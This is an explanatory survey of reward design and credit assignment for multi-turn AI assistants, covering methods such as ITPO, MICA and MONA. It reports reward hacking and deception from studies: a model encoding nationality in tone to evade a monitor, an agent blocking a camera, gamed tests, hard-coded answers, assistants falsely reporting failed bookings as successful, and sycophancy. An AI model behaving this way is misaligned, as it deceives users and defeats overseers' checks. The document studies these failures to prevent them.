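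The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on three tasks, with a larger language model simulating the user. In the tutoring task, a student revealed a mathematics problem piece by piece. In the writing task, the user guided the assistant towards a target document. In the medical task, a patient described symptoms and the assistant had to give a diagnosis and a recommendation. The table shows the results with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group.

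| How training divided the result | Tutoring, accuracy | Writing, BLEU | Medical score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole result to every turn | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random shares | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
| Shares from a judge model | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| Likelihood ratios for single tokens | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| ITPO, normalised | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

The normalised version did best on all three tasks, despite its weakness with failed conversations. Wang and colleagues report a 34% improvement in tutoring over giving every turn the whole result, but their score also penalises length, and accuracy alone rose by 3.4 points. The ranking changed with the algorithm. With GRPO, plain ITPO had the same tutoring accuracy as the whole-result baseline, and single-token ratios did better than both.

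Three experts marked the best and worst turns in 32 conversations. The normalised version of ITPO matched 48 of their 64 choices, plain ITPO matched 47, and random guessing would have matched about 16. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a general language model from Google, matched 58. The training comparison used a much smaller judge model, so the experiments don't show whether a better judge would have done as well as ITPO. The experts judged the quality of each reply, which can differ from its effect on the outcome.

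### Predicting the result with a critic

A *critic* is a model that predicts the return from the current point. If it predicts 0.6 before the assistant reads the flight details back and 0.8 before the next turn, the read-back gets a credit of about +0.2.

The user replies between the two predictions, so a turn's credit depends partly on luck. If the traveller happens to mention flexible dates, the prediction rises and the assistant's last message gets the credit, even if it did nothing to prompt the reply. Averaging over many conversations reduces this error. The credit usually also includes later changes in the prediction, with less weight the later they come, because a turn's effect may show only later.

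Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, trained a critic with two outputs. One predicts the return before each message and the other before each token, so that training can find both the bad turn and the bad tokens within it. The method combines the two as

A = A_turn + α(A_token − average of A_token in this message)

where α sets how much the tokens matter. Suppose the turn that booked the wrong night has an advantage of −0.7, and three parts of the message, "hotel booked from", "14" and "September", have token advantages of −0.1, −1.0 and −0.1. Their average is −0.4. With α = 1, the three parts end up with −0.4, −1.3 and −0.4. The average is still −0.7, but most of the blame falls on "14".

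On WebShop, a simulated shopping website, subtracting the average raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 55.0% to 72.8%. Without the subtraction, adding the two advantages worked less well than using the token advantages alone (67.4%) or the turn advantages alone (59.8%).

VETTA's lead over other methods shrank with a larger model. On WebShop, it beat the best alternative by 6.4 points at 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.8 points at 7 billion (76.0% compared with 75.2%). Chen and colleagues tested each trained model using three random seeds for text generation, so their error margins don't include the variation between training runs, which could easily exceed 0.8 points.

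Chen and colleagues built a critic from only the first 2 of a language model's 28 layers, which cut the critic's computing time by 87% on household tasks and 91% on WebShop. The smaller critic took up about 4% of the time in each training step, compared with more than a quarter for the full critic, and success rates were higher.

None of VETTA's tests involved a conversation with a user. Wang and colleagues did test conversations with users. When both methods learned from the final result, training with a critic gave lower tutoring and medical scores than RLOO without one. They attribute this to the difficulty of predicting results when users with the same goal behave so differently. They didn't test VETTA's two-layer critic, which may do better.

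### Following the user's state

Emotional support has no single moment of success like a confirmed booking, and two attempts at the same conversation diverge after the first reply. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracks the simulated user's state with three numbers, which measure how much the user still needs to feel understood, to have their feelings acknowledged, and to get help moving forward. When all three reach zero, the assistant has met those needs.

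After every reply, a judge model estimates how the numbers changed. The reply's immediate reward is the reduction in their distance from zero. If the numbers go from (3, 4, 0) to (0, 4, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 4, so the reward is 1.

A good reply, such as a question about a painful subject, can raise the distance now and lower it three turns later. MICA therefore also calculates the return from each turn, with a discount factor of 0.95. It compares each return with those at the same turn number in other attempts, because returns change systematically over a conversation. Immediate rewards show no such trend, so MICA compares them across all turns in the group. It averages the two results to get the final advantage.

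The table shows scores on the EMPA empathy test, averaged over three random seeds.

| Training | 7-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.7 | 68.9 |
| GRPO, with the turn rewards added up | 28.2 | 73.6 |
| Each turn's immediate reward | 50.3 | 78.3 |
| MICA | 58.2 | 84.2 |

This is the clearest evidence that dividing credit between turns helps in dialogue, because all the trained versions used the same turn rewards, but GRPO used only their sum. For the smaller model, rewarding each turn separately raised the score by another 22 points, and accounting for its later effects added 8. Replacing the judge model changed MICA's average scores by at most 2.7 points. However, the training environment came from the same benchmark as the test, so the improvement may differ in size in other conversations.

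*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reuses a state that its simulator already tracks to reward each turn. The state scores the user's negative emotion and their relationship with the assistant, each from 0 to 100. The reward is the average of the fall in negative emotion and the rise in the relationship score, divided by 100. If negative emotion falls from 75 to 65 and the relationship score rises from 16 to 26, the reward is 0.1. Training with both these rewards and the final result raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from −22.4 to +22.4, where 0 means that the user's state has not improved overall. That comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the turn rewards.

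A reward for improving someone's mood can penalise a necessary refusal. EIBench includes scenes in which the user pushes the assistant to give up a boundary, and the ending is good if the assistant keeps the boundary and the user is less frustrated. The formula for each turn makes no exception for these scenes, so a correct refusal loses reward if it makes the user angrier. A travel assistant rewarded in this way might also lose reward for telling a traveller that no matching hotel exists.

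### Tracking how predictable the right answer becomes

Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, worked on agents that search through documents to answer a question. The correct answer is available during training. After each search or page, a frozen copy of the language model calculates how probable that answer is given everything the agent has found. Let d be the gap that remains, measured as the negative of the average log-probability per token, plus a small constant. The credit for a step is

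δ = log(gap before / gap after)

A step that halves the gap earns log 2, or about 0.69, and one that makes the answer less predictable earns a negative amount. A series of steps that ends where it began earns nothing in total, because the credits cancel, as they do with potential-based rewards.

A search often returns only a list of links, and the gap doesn't shrink until the agent opens one. TRACE therefore gives each step a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Suppose a search leaves the gap at 4, opening a page cuts it to 1, and another search changes nothing. The first search gets 0.8 × log 4 / 2.44, or about 0.45. Because the average includes later steps, a pointless search just before the page was opened would have received the same credit.

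On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of long searches in a fixed collection of documents, the method raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 7.2% to 35.6% and a 30-billion-parameter model from 8.4% to 42.6%. GRPO with only the final result reached 30.0% and 36.4%, so most of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself, and the turn credit added about 6 points. The turn credit had to remain a supplement, because giving it too much weight lowered the smaller model's score to 31.1%. Tao and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once and advise against reading much into small differences.

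For the travel assistant, the "answer" could be the correct itinerary, including the flight number, hotel and dates. Asking for the dates would earn credit because the traveller's reply makes the itinerary more predictable. But a flexible traveller would accept several itineraries, and progress towards one that isn't recorded as correct might earn nothing. The measure also rewards finding information rather than acting on it. Once the assistant knows the right hotel, booking the room doesn't make the answer any more predictable.

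### Valuing a question by what it reveals

Language models rarely respond to a vague request with a question. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, removed details from real requests to an AI assistant and gave the edited requests to seven models. None of the models responded with a question in more than 11% of cases. Because the researchers knew what they had removed, they could count how many missing facts each question recovered.

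Their method maps out possible conversations before training:

1. A strong language model that knows the missing facts proposes several questions, and a simulated user answers each one.
2. Each answer leads to a new point on the map, defined by the set of facts known so far. If two conversations have uncovered the same facts, they share a point.
3. A question's reward is the value of the facts it recovers plus a *lookahead value*, the average result of the paths that continue from there. The result of a path is the quality of the final answer minus a small cost for each turn.
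4. The algorithm compares the questions at each point with one another, and the assistant learns to imitate the better ones more strongly.

Suppose the assistant knows only the destination. In the table, each recovered fact adds 0.1 to the reward and each turn subtracts 0.05. A question that recovers nothing gets the average lookahead value at that point, minus 0.05 for the turn.

| Question | New facts | Lookahead value | Reward |
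| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When are you travelling, and how many of you? | 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| When are you travelling? | 1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Have you been there before? | 0 | – | 0.70 |

A 27-billion-parameter model trained this way asked questions in response to 91% of the vaguest requests, up from 2%, and only 5% of complete ones. Its score for how well final answers matched the full request rose from 0.38 to 0.67. When trained without the lookahead value, the model scored 0.60, slightly below the 0.63 achieved by simply imitating the best paths. Counting facts alone is therefore a poor way to choose which question to ask.

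The trained model also completed 24.7% of tasks in MultiWOZ conversations it hadn't trained on, up from 11.4% before training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 39.9% without this training.

Sharing points makes the map small enough to build and lets the method compare different questions from what it treats as the same situation. But a point records only the facts, so a traveller who has given three details in one reply shares a point with one who has answered three separate questions, although the second may be close to hanging up. The simulated user never gets impatient and always answers a relevant question, so the researchers describe their gains as a likely upper bound. They also warn that an assistant trained to ask questions could collect personal information it doesn't need.

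### When the records can't show the sign

All these methods produce a number for each turn, but that number may not be the turn's effect. Zhang's survey proves that a developer can measure the effect by restoring the conversation to the same point, trying each of two messages, and continuing under the same rules each time. The average difference in outcome is then an unbiased estimate of the turn's effect, but only under those rules, which include the particular simulator.

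Restoring a conversation requires the same transcript, the same hidden goal for the simulator, and the same seats in the airline's database. Even then, a language model may continue the same text differently each time. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to see how much they differ by chance.

With transcripts alone, a developer may be unable to tell whether a turn helped or hurt. Zhang's proof uses a hidden coin flip, which the free-breakfast offer from the recorded calls can illustrate. Half of callers are hesitant and half are decided. A human agent can hear the difference, but the transcript doesn't record it. The agent mentions breakfast to every hesitant caller and to no decided one, and everybody books. Two explanations fit the records equally well:

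| Caller | What happened | Explanation A | Explanation B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hesitant | Heard the offer and booked | Would have left without the offer | Would have booked anyway |
| Decided | Heard no offer and booked | Would also have booked with the offer | The offer would have put them off |
| Average effect of the offer | | +½ | −½ |

Under explanation A, the offer wins over the hesitant half and makes no difference to the rest. Under B, it would lose the rest and makes no difference to the hesitant half. Both explanations produce identical transcripts, so neither more transcripts nor a better reward model would show which one is right.

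We could answer the question by restoring the state or by using logs that meet two conditions. *Exchangeability* means that among callers in the same recorded situation, the agent's choice is unrelated to how they would have reacted to either choice. *Positivity* means that both choices occur in every such situation. The breakfast records violate exchangeability because the agent responded to the caller's tone of voice, which nobody recorded. Even if the tone were recorded, the records would violate positivity, because the agent always made the offer to hesitant callers and never to decided ones.

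Zhang therefore ranks evidence in four tiers: restored states, logs that meet both conditions, a model's account of what would have happened otherwise, and predictions. The critic and the likelihood ratios are predictions. So are the judge's scores in MICA and the answer probabilities in TRACE, unless somebody has checked them against restored conversations. Predictions can still improve training, as the results above show, but they don't prove that a particular message caused a sale.

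### What this means for human users

We can measure a message's average effect on many people, but not its effect on one real traveller. That would require returning the traveller to the moment before the offer, and asking them again doesn't work because they remember the first conversation.

The developer can have the assistant choose at random, at a fixed point in the conversation, whether to mention breakfast. The choice then can't depend on anything hidden about the caller, and both options occur, so the difference in booking rates estimates the offer's average effect. A language model already chooses its words partly at random. If the developer has logged all of the model's input, its choices can't depend on anything about the caller that is missing from the log, such as tone of voice. This makes the logs safer to use than recordings of human agents. But two long conversations almost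 never have the same text, so the developer still has to decide which situations to treat as alike.

These experiments need many callers. If the offer raises bookings from 60% to 65%, each group needs about 1,500 callers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is feasible for a few important decisions, but not for every turn of every conversation. Random choice is also unacceptable when one option could harm someone, such as not checking a passenger's name.

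### Choosing a method

Nobody has compared these methods on the same dialogue task, so the table lists what each one requires and where it has worked, without ranking them.

| Method | What it requires | Extra work | Where it has worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated continuations | States that the developer can restore | Many extra conversations | Mathematical reasoning |
| ITPO | A final score | Training a second model as large as the assistant | Tutoring, writing and medical dialogue with simulated users |
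| VETTA | Rewards from the environment, even if only at the end | Training a small critic | Household, shopping, puzzle and science tasks |
| MICA | A measure of the user's state after every turn | A judgement of every reply | Emotional support with simulated users |
| TRACE | A short correct answer | Scoring the answer with a frozen model after every step | Document search |
| Map of questions | A list of the missing facts | Building the map in advance with a strong model and a simulator | Vague requests |

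ITPO's second copy is a separate reward model that has to fit in memory during training, although Zhang's survey describes ITPO as not needing one. The map of questions needs no simulator once training starts, which helps most when the developer wants to train several versions of the assistant.

For the flight and hotel, the simulator's stored goal supplies the list of missing facts, so the map suits the turns in which the assistant asks questions. It doesn't cover booking the room or dealing with a cancelled flight. ITPO or a critic could handle those turns, since both can learn from a final check of the bookings. If the developer has a good measure of unmet requirements, MICA's combination of immediate and later progress is another option.

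Whichever method the developer picks, it is worth checking its credit estimates against real continuations from a small sample of restored points. Large effects show up in only a few continuations. With the chances in the four-turn example, ten continuations from just before the hotel booking would produce about eight successes, and ten from just after it about one. If the method gave that turn positive credit, the developer should give the method's estimates less weight or train on the final result alone.

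## Rewarding steps when no one can judge the result

Every method for dividing credit among turns starts from a known result, such as a completed booking. In some conversations, the result isn't known in time. A patient who asks an assistant about persistent tiredness may find out only months later whether the advice was good, and by then much else will have affected their health. An assistant that runs month-long projects gets at most twelve results a year from each client. Sometimes the result arrives promptly, but the person judging it lacks the expertise to do so.

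### When the agent has the better information

In 2016, Paul Christiano described the *reward engineering problem*, a term he took from Daniel Dewey. An agent produces a transcript, an evaluator scores it between 0 and 1, and training makes the agent better at getting high scores. The problem is to design the evaluation so that the agent scores highest by making good decisions. Christiano allowed the evaluator to consult a second agent, more intelligent than the one in training, any number of times.

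Scoring can fail even then. In Christiano's example, an agent that is supposed to draw an original picture copies an existing one and changes a few details. To rule out copying, an evaluator would have to consider every existing picture, though the agent needed only one. A travel assistant creates the same difficulty when it writes "This is the cheapest hotel that meets your needs", because it can write this after reading one listing, but an evaluator has to read them all to check it.

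The evaluator could ask how the assistant chose the hotel. But an honest answer such as "I read one listing" would lower the score, so training only for high scores would discourage it.

An agent can be trained to copy an expert instead of being scored, but this can fail when the agent is less skilled. Suppose an expert stacks blocks quickly and the tower stands 99% of the time. A clumsier agent that copies the expert's speed may knock the tower down every time, when it should have worked slowly. Inferring a reward from the expert's behaviour can also fail, because an expert who always builds perfect towers never shows whether a short, stable tower is better than a tall, shaky one.

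### Assistants that help to judge other assistants

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which people first train an assistant on a task they can judge unaided. That assistant then helps them judge a second assistant's work on a harder task, the second helps them judge a third's, and so on.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" gives the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for every score would be far too slow for a person, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each helper has an easier job than the novelist, and people can train it in the same way as the novelist.

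A helper would also make it easier to check the claim that a hotel is the cheapest, by searching for a cheaper one that meets the same needs. If it finds one, the evaluator only has to compare two listings. Leike and colleagues express this pattern as a logical statement that there is a proposal *x* such that, for every response *y*, the evaluator's test holds. Further levels of help correspond to longer chains of "there is" and "for every".

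The proposal assumes that judging work is easier than doing it, which is often true. For example, finding a round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once can take a huge amount of computation, but checking a proposed route is quick. The assumption can fail when an evaluator works alone, as with the copied picture, and a helper solves this problem only if it is good at finding the original.

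The helpers also have to cover everything that matters. If none of them checks whether the novel is original, training may make it more or less original. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose a list of things to check while another looks for omissions. They leave open whether a helper's small mistakes would grow into larger ones at the next level.

### Summarising books that the judges haven't read

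In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this idea at OpenAI. Their labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as a typical sub-task. In the time they took to produce 100,000 labels for sub-tasks, they could have read and summarised at most 2,000 books.

Their method built each summary in layers:

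1. A program split the book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens each.
2. A version of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, summarised each passage. Its input also included earlier summaries, so that it had some of the story so far.
3. The model summarised groups of 10 to 13 of these summaries, then summarised the results, usually reaching the whole book after three rounds of combining.
4. At each level, people wrote example summaries or compared two attempts. A reward model learned from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning trained the summariser on its scores.

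Each summary was a separate episode, and no reward passed from one part of the tree to another. The labellers judged each summary only against its immediate input. Above the bottom level, that input consisted of other summaries, so nobody had to read the whole book.

For the final test, two labellers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than human ones, and they often read like lists of events.

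Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because they contained errors from every level. Training on the first group of passages and their combined summary worked about as well as training on the whole tree. The last large model trained on the whole tree was worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues had no convincing explanation. One possible cause is that their labellers agreed less often when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

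Books suit this experiment because people can check the final result given enough time. The experiment shows that quick judgements of parts can train a model to do a large task passably, but it doesn't test whether the method works when nobody can check the whole.

### Good parts that make a bad trip

The model saw only one passage from a chapter of *Pride and Prejudice* and summarised a request for the heroine's hand as a proposal of marriage. The full chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. Wu and colleagues expect similar trouble with mystery novels, where a detail becomes important much later, and with feelings that build up through hints too small to appear in any chapter summary.

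Both kinds of loss can happen in the flight and hotel booking. Suppose a traveller says at the start that the trip must cost no more than $900, and a different reviewer approves each purchase.

| Purchase | Price | Reviewer's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flights | $520 | Good fare |
| Seats together | $40 | Sensible |
| Checked bag | $60 | Normal price |
| Hotel | $330 | Good value |
| Breakfast | $50 | Reasonable |
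| Total | $1,000 | Nobody checked |

Every verdict is defensible, but the trip is $100 over budget, which a final reviewer who added up the prices would notice. Now suppose the flight lands at 11.50 p.m. and the hotel's front desk closes at 11. A final reviewer who receives only "flight on 4 September" and "hotel from 4 September" will miss the problem, because the flight reviewer didn't need the arrival time and so didn't pass it on.

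Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the original text when a summary looked wrong, but their models couldn't take in enough text at once. For the trip, the final reviewer should have the complete bookings and a helper that can answer questions about them, though the reviewer still has to ask the right question.

### Checking the steps or the answer

Mathematics problems made it possible to compare *outcome supervision*, which bases rewards on the final answer, with *process supervision*, which bases them on each step of the reasoning.

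Rewarding the final answer can encourage mistakes that rewarding each step would discourage. Suppose an assistant has to work out when a flight from Toronto reaches Los Angeles, where clocks are three hours behind. The flight leaves at 6 p.m. and takes five hours, so it lands at 8 p.m. local time. An assistant that misreads five hours as two and forgets the time difference also gets 8 p.m., so it earns the reward for the answer despite both mistakes.

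*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) found that outcome feedback was enough to get correct answers and needed fewer human labels than process feedback, which judges the steps. Getting sound reasoning as well required process feedback or a good approximation of it. The paper recommends outcome feedback when success can be measured reliably and completely, and process feedback otherwise.

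Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained otherwise identical reward models on different kinds of labels, using between 1 and 200 solutions to each problem. Models trained on step labels from a larger reward model did better at every amount of data than models trained on either of two kinds of outcome label. One kind was based only on the final answer, so solutions that reached the right result through bad reasoning were labelled correct. Lightman and colleagues warn that their problem set probably exaggerates this weakness. The other kind came from the same larger reward model.

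Language models such as DeepSeek-R1 then learned to reason well from final answers alone, which weakened the case for paying people to label steps. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) calls outcome rewards highly effective but notes that they still give credit for correct answers reached through invalid reasoning. One of the paper's rewards gives credit for the answer only if every step also passes a check.

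Researchers have also found cheaper ways to label steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several methods that continue a solution from each step and label the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer, much like the repeated continuations used to measure a turn's credit. These labels don't help when nobody can check the answer. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned judge of steps can also be exploited, and uses programs to check the steps instead. A program can check a date or a price, but not whether a reply is sympathetic.

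#### Long tasks

Long tasks are hard to learn even when the result can be judged, because an untrained agent rarely completes one. *h1* (2025) therefore trains on short tasks first and gradually lengthens them. In a simplified mathematical model, this approach needs exponentially fewer examples than starting with the longest tasks, and does as well as rewarding every step.

Rewarding shorter segments can also make training more stable. In *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026), a model learning to write long texts from one final score collapsed after about 80 training steps when it had no penalty for moving away from its starting version. Scoring shorter segments avoided the collapse. In a comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, segment scores slowed each training step from 45.2 to 52.8 seconds, but the model reached the target quality in 4.4 hours. Training with only the final score took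 more than 5.6 hours and remained unstable.

A developer can use either method for a long trip if a program can check the bookings. Gradually lengthening the task doesn't help with the tired patient, because even a short conversation doesn't quickly produce a result the developer can trust.

### Optimising one step at a time

An agent that is scored at every step can still plan to exploit a later score. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds future rewards to the value of an early step, so the agent can learn to use that step to make later rewards easier to earn. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking* when the agent needs at least two steps together to earn the undeserved reward.

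Suppose the travel assistant first writes a checklist of the traveller's requirements and then makes the bookings. A judge approves the checklist if every line is accurate, and a program rewards bookings that satisfy it. The assistant can leave out the check-in date and still get the checklist approved, because the remaining lines are accurate, and the shorter checklist is easier to satisfy. The rewards in the table are invented.

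| Checklist | Approval | Expected reward for the bookings | Total under ordinary training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Includes the dates | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Leaves out the dates | 0.10 | 0.95 | 1.05 |

Ordinary training favours the vague checklist. MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) updates the checklist message using only that message's approval score of 0.10, so the vague version no longer has an advantage, even though the judge never noticed the trick. If the judge slightly prefers complete checklists, the assistant learns to write those.

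In general, MONA chooses the action that maximises

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent itself ignores future rewards, as if the discount factor were 0. All the foresight in the training signal comes from the overseer. Training a chatbot on ratings of single replies already works in a similar way.

#### Three experiments

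Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary reinforcement learning with MONA in three environments, using the same rewards for both. Two of the environments used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each.

In the programming task, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. Ordinary training produced tests that all had the same correct answer. For example, if every test of a program for recognising isosceles triangles uses an isosceles triangle, a program that always returns "True" passes. The measured reward was high, but the programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. Training with MONA produced less measured reward but better programs.

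In the loan task, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while cash flow matched that decision only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. Its decisions scored higher than they could have without nationality, and it almost never triggered the monitor. Changing only the nationality label sharply reduced the score, which confirmed that the decisions depended on nationality. With MONA, changing the label made almost no difference to the score.

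The third environment, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, but a camera ended the episode when it detected the first box. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. In data that Farquhar and colleagues released from a neural-network version, the ordinary agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes and the MONA agent in none.

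#### What the agent gave up

The MONA agents earned less measured reward in these environments, but most of the difference was reward the designers hadn't meant to give. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a more worrying drawback, the loss of good plans that the overseer wouldn't have thought of.

MONA also does not prevent reward hacks that take only one step. The programming model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, reports that current agents often hard-code test answers like this. A travel assistant could also earn approval with a single flattering or misleading message. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

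Approval must not depend on what the agent's action led to. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model make the decision after each rewritten application, and used its result as the approval. The model again learned to convey nationality, because the tone influenced the frozen copy. Estimating turn credit from final results has the same problem. It can train a capable assistant, but it restores the incentive that MONA removes.

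#### Replacing the perfect overseer

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a program that could calculate the value of the intended behaviour. Adding noise made the MONA agent less reliable, but letting it plan a few steps ahead restored good performance without the hack. Real overseers can't calculate this value so easily. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used simple classifiers trained to predict whether an action belonged to intended or hacking behaviour. The approval was the probability of intended behaviour minus the probability of hacking.

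In Heath's best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended in only 11.9% of episodes, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails has few chances to cheat. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original experiments used about a million, and he ran most settings only once. Longer training might have taught the agent to do the task, to hack the reward, or both.

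### Plans the overseer can't foresee

In its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who rewarded moves for looking sensible would have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues concede that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, but reply that the rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising plan that wins is a good plan. When the reward is imperfect, a surprising plan with a high score may be a good new strategy or may exploit a flaw in the reward, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

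In dialogue, rating steps without hindsight could make training much less effective. In Yu and colleagues' role-plays, training on ratings made in hindsight led to much higher goal scores than training on ratings made without reading the rest of the conversation. However, hindsight ratings can also reward a misleading claim that works.

Hindsight can instead help an overseer resist flattery. Farquhar and colleagues mention a proposal by Liang and others (2025) to show evaluators the simulated consequences of an answer before they rate it. A traveller who sees the wrong check-in date may rate a cheerful confirmation lower. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to deal with single bad messages by improving oversight, because rewards based on consequences make multi-step hacks possible again. Whether flattery or multi-step hacking is the greater danger depends on the task, and their experiments don't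 compare the two approaches in long conversations.

An agent trained on approval can do more than copy its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do from the next state, the MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can choose the action with the best prospects, even if the expert would have chosen another. If approval perfectly predicted the results of the best possible continuation, the agent would behave optimally, but nobody can make such predictions about a patient's health or a month-long project.

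Short-sighted training also doesn't guarantee a short-sighted agent. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's objection that a model may learn to plan internally even if training never rewards it for later steps. They accept that MONA removes one incentive to hack and can't rule out hacks the model pursues for other reasons.

The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, where it says monitoring and correcting bad behaviour is enough, except where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. A developer can also choose an intermediate setting, in which the agent optimises its rewards over the next few turns and approval covers everything after that. In Camera Dropbox, longer planning tended to improve performance but also made the hack more likely.

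A program can check most of the result for the flight and hotel, so Uesato and colleagues' advice supports an outcome reward for the bookings. Approving single messages suits what the program can't check, such as whether the assistant explained the cancellation rules honestly. For the tired patient, a doctor could approve a question about medication or a referral for a blood test long before anyone knows the outcome. The developer can still collect the outcomes months later and use them to test how well the doctor's approvals predicted them. Retraining the approval model to predict those outcomes might help it recognise better advice, but it would also move the system back towards outcome rewards and the exploits they allow.

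## How agents exploit dialogue rewards, and how to test for it

A travel assistant can earn reward it doesn't deserve even when a program checks its bookings and an overseer approves its messages. It can please a traveller who doesn't know that the booking failed, write whatever tends to score well with a judge model, or rely on a simulated user being easier to deal with than a real one. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was 11.3 hours of a skilled person's work under one way of scoring cheating and over 270 hours under another.

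### Exploiting the user

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one of their four settings, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. At other times it questioned whether the user should travel at all, or kept asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong. The false claim takes only one message, so MONA's short-sighted training wouldn't prevent it if the approval came from the same ratings.

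In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as taking drugs, and some gave good ratings when it encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users did so, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the result also holds without that hint.

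Two remedies worked poorly. In the therapy setting, adding ordinary safety examples to the training data made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the data. In the booking setting, a judge model removed harmful conversations from the data. This stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) often showed no change after the harmful training.

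The ratings in these experiments came from language models whose instructions made them exploitable, so the results don't show how often real users reward such behaviour. A milder case at OpenAI involved real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

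OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update. The user trial couldn't show whether the testers' concern was justified because it measured approval, which a sycophantic model is good at winning.

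In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the incident, OpenAI promised to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight. For the travel assistant, that could mean asking for the rating after the traveller has checked in. A late rating would expose a hotel booking that never existed, but a traveller who had cancelled the trip on the assistant's advice might still be grateful.

The average rate of sycophancy can also be low even when sycophancy is common in a few kinds of conversation. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

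### Exploiting the judge model

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Unlike random noise, bias consistently favours some kinds of answer, such as long or flattering ones. Training can therefore raise the score by increasing the bias term while true quality stays the same or falls. Judges may also favour answers that claim to be correct. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that trained models made such claims about their own answers, and that scores fell when the judge was told not to reward the claims.

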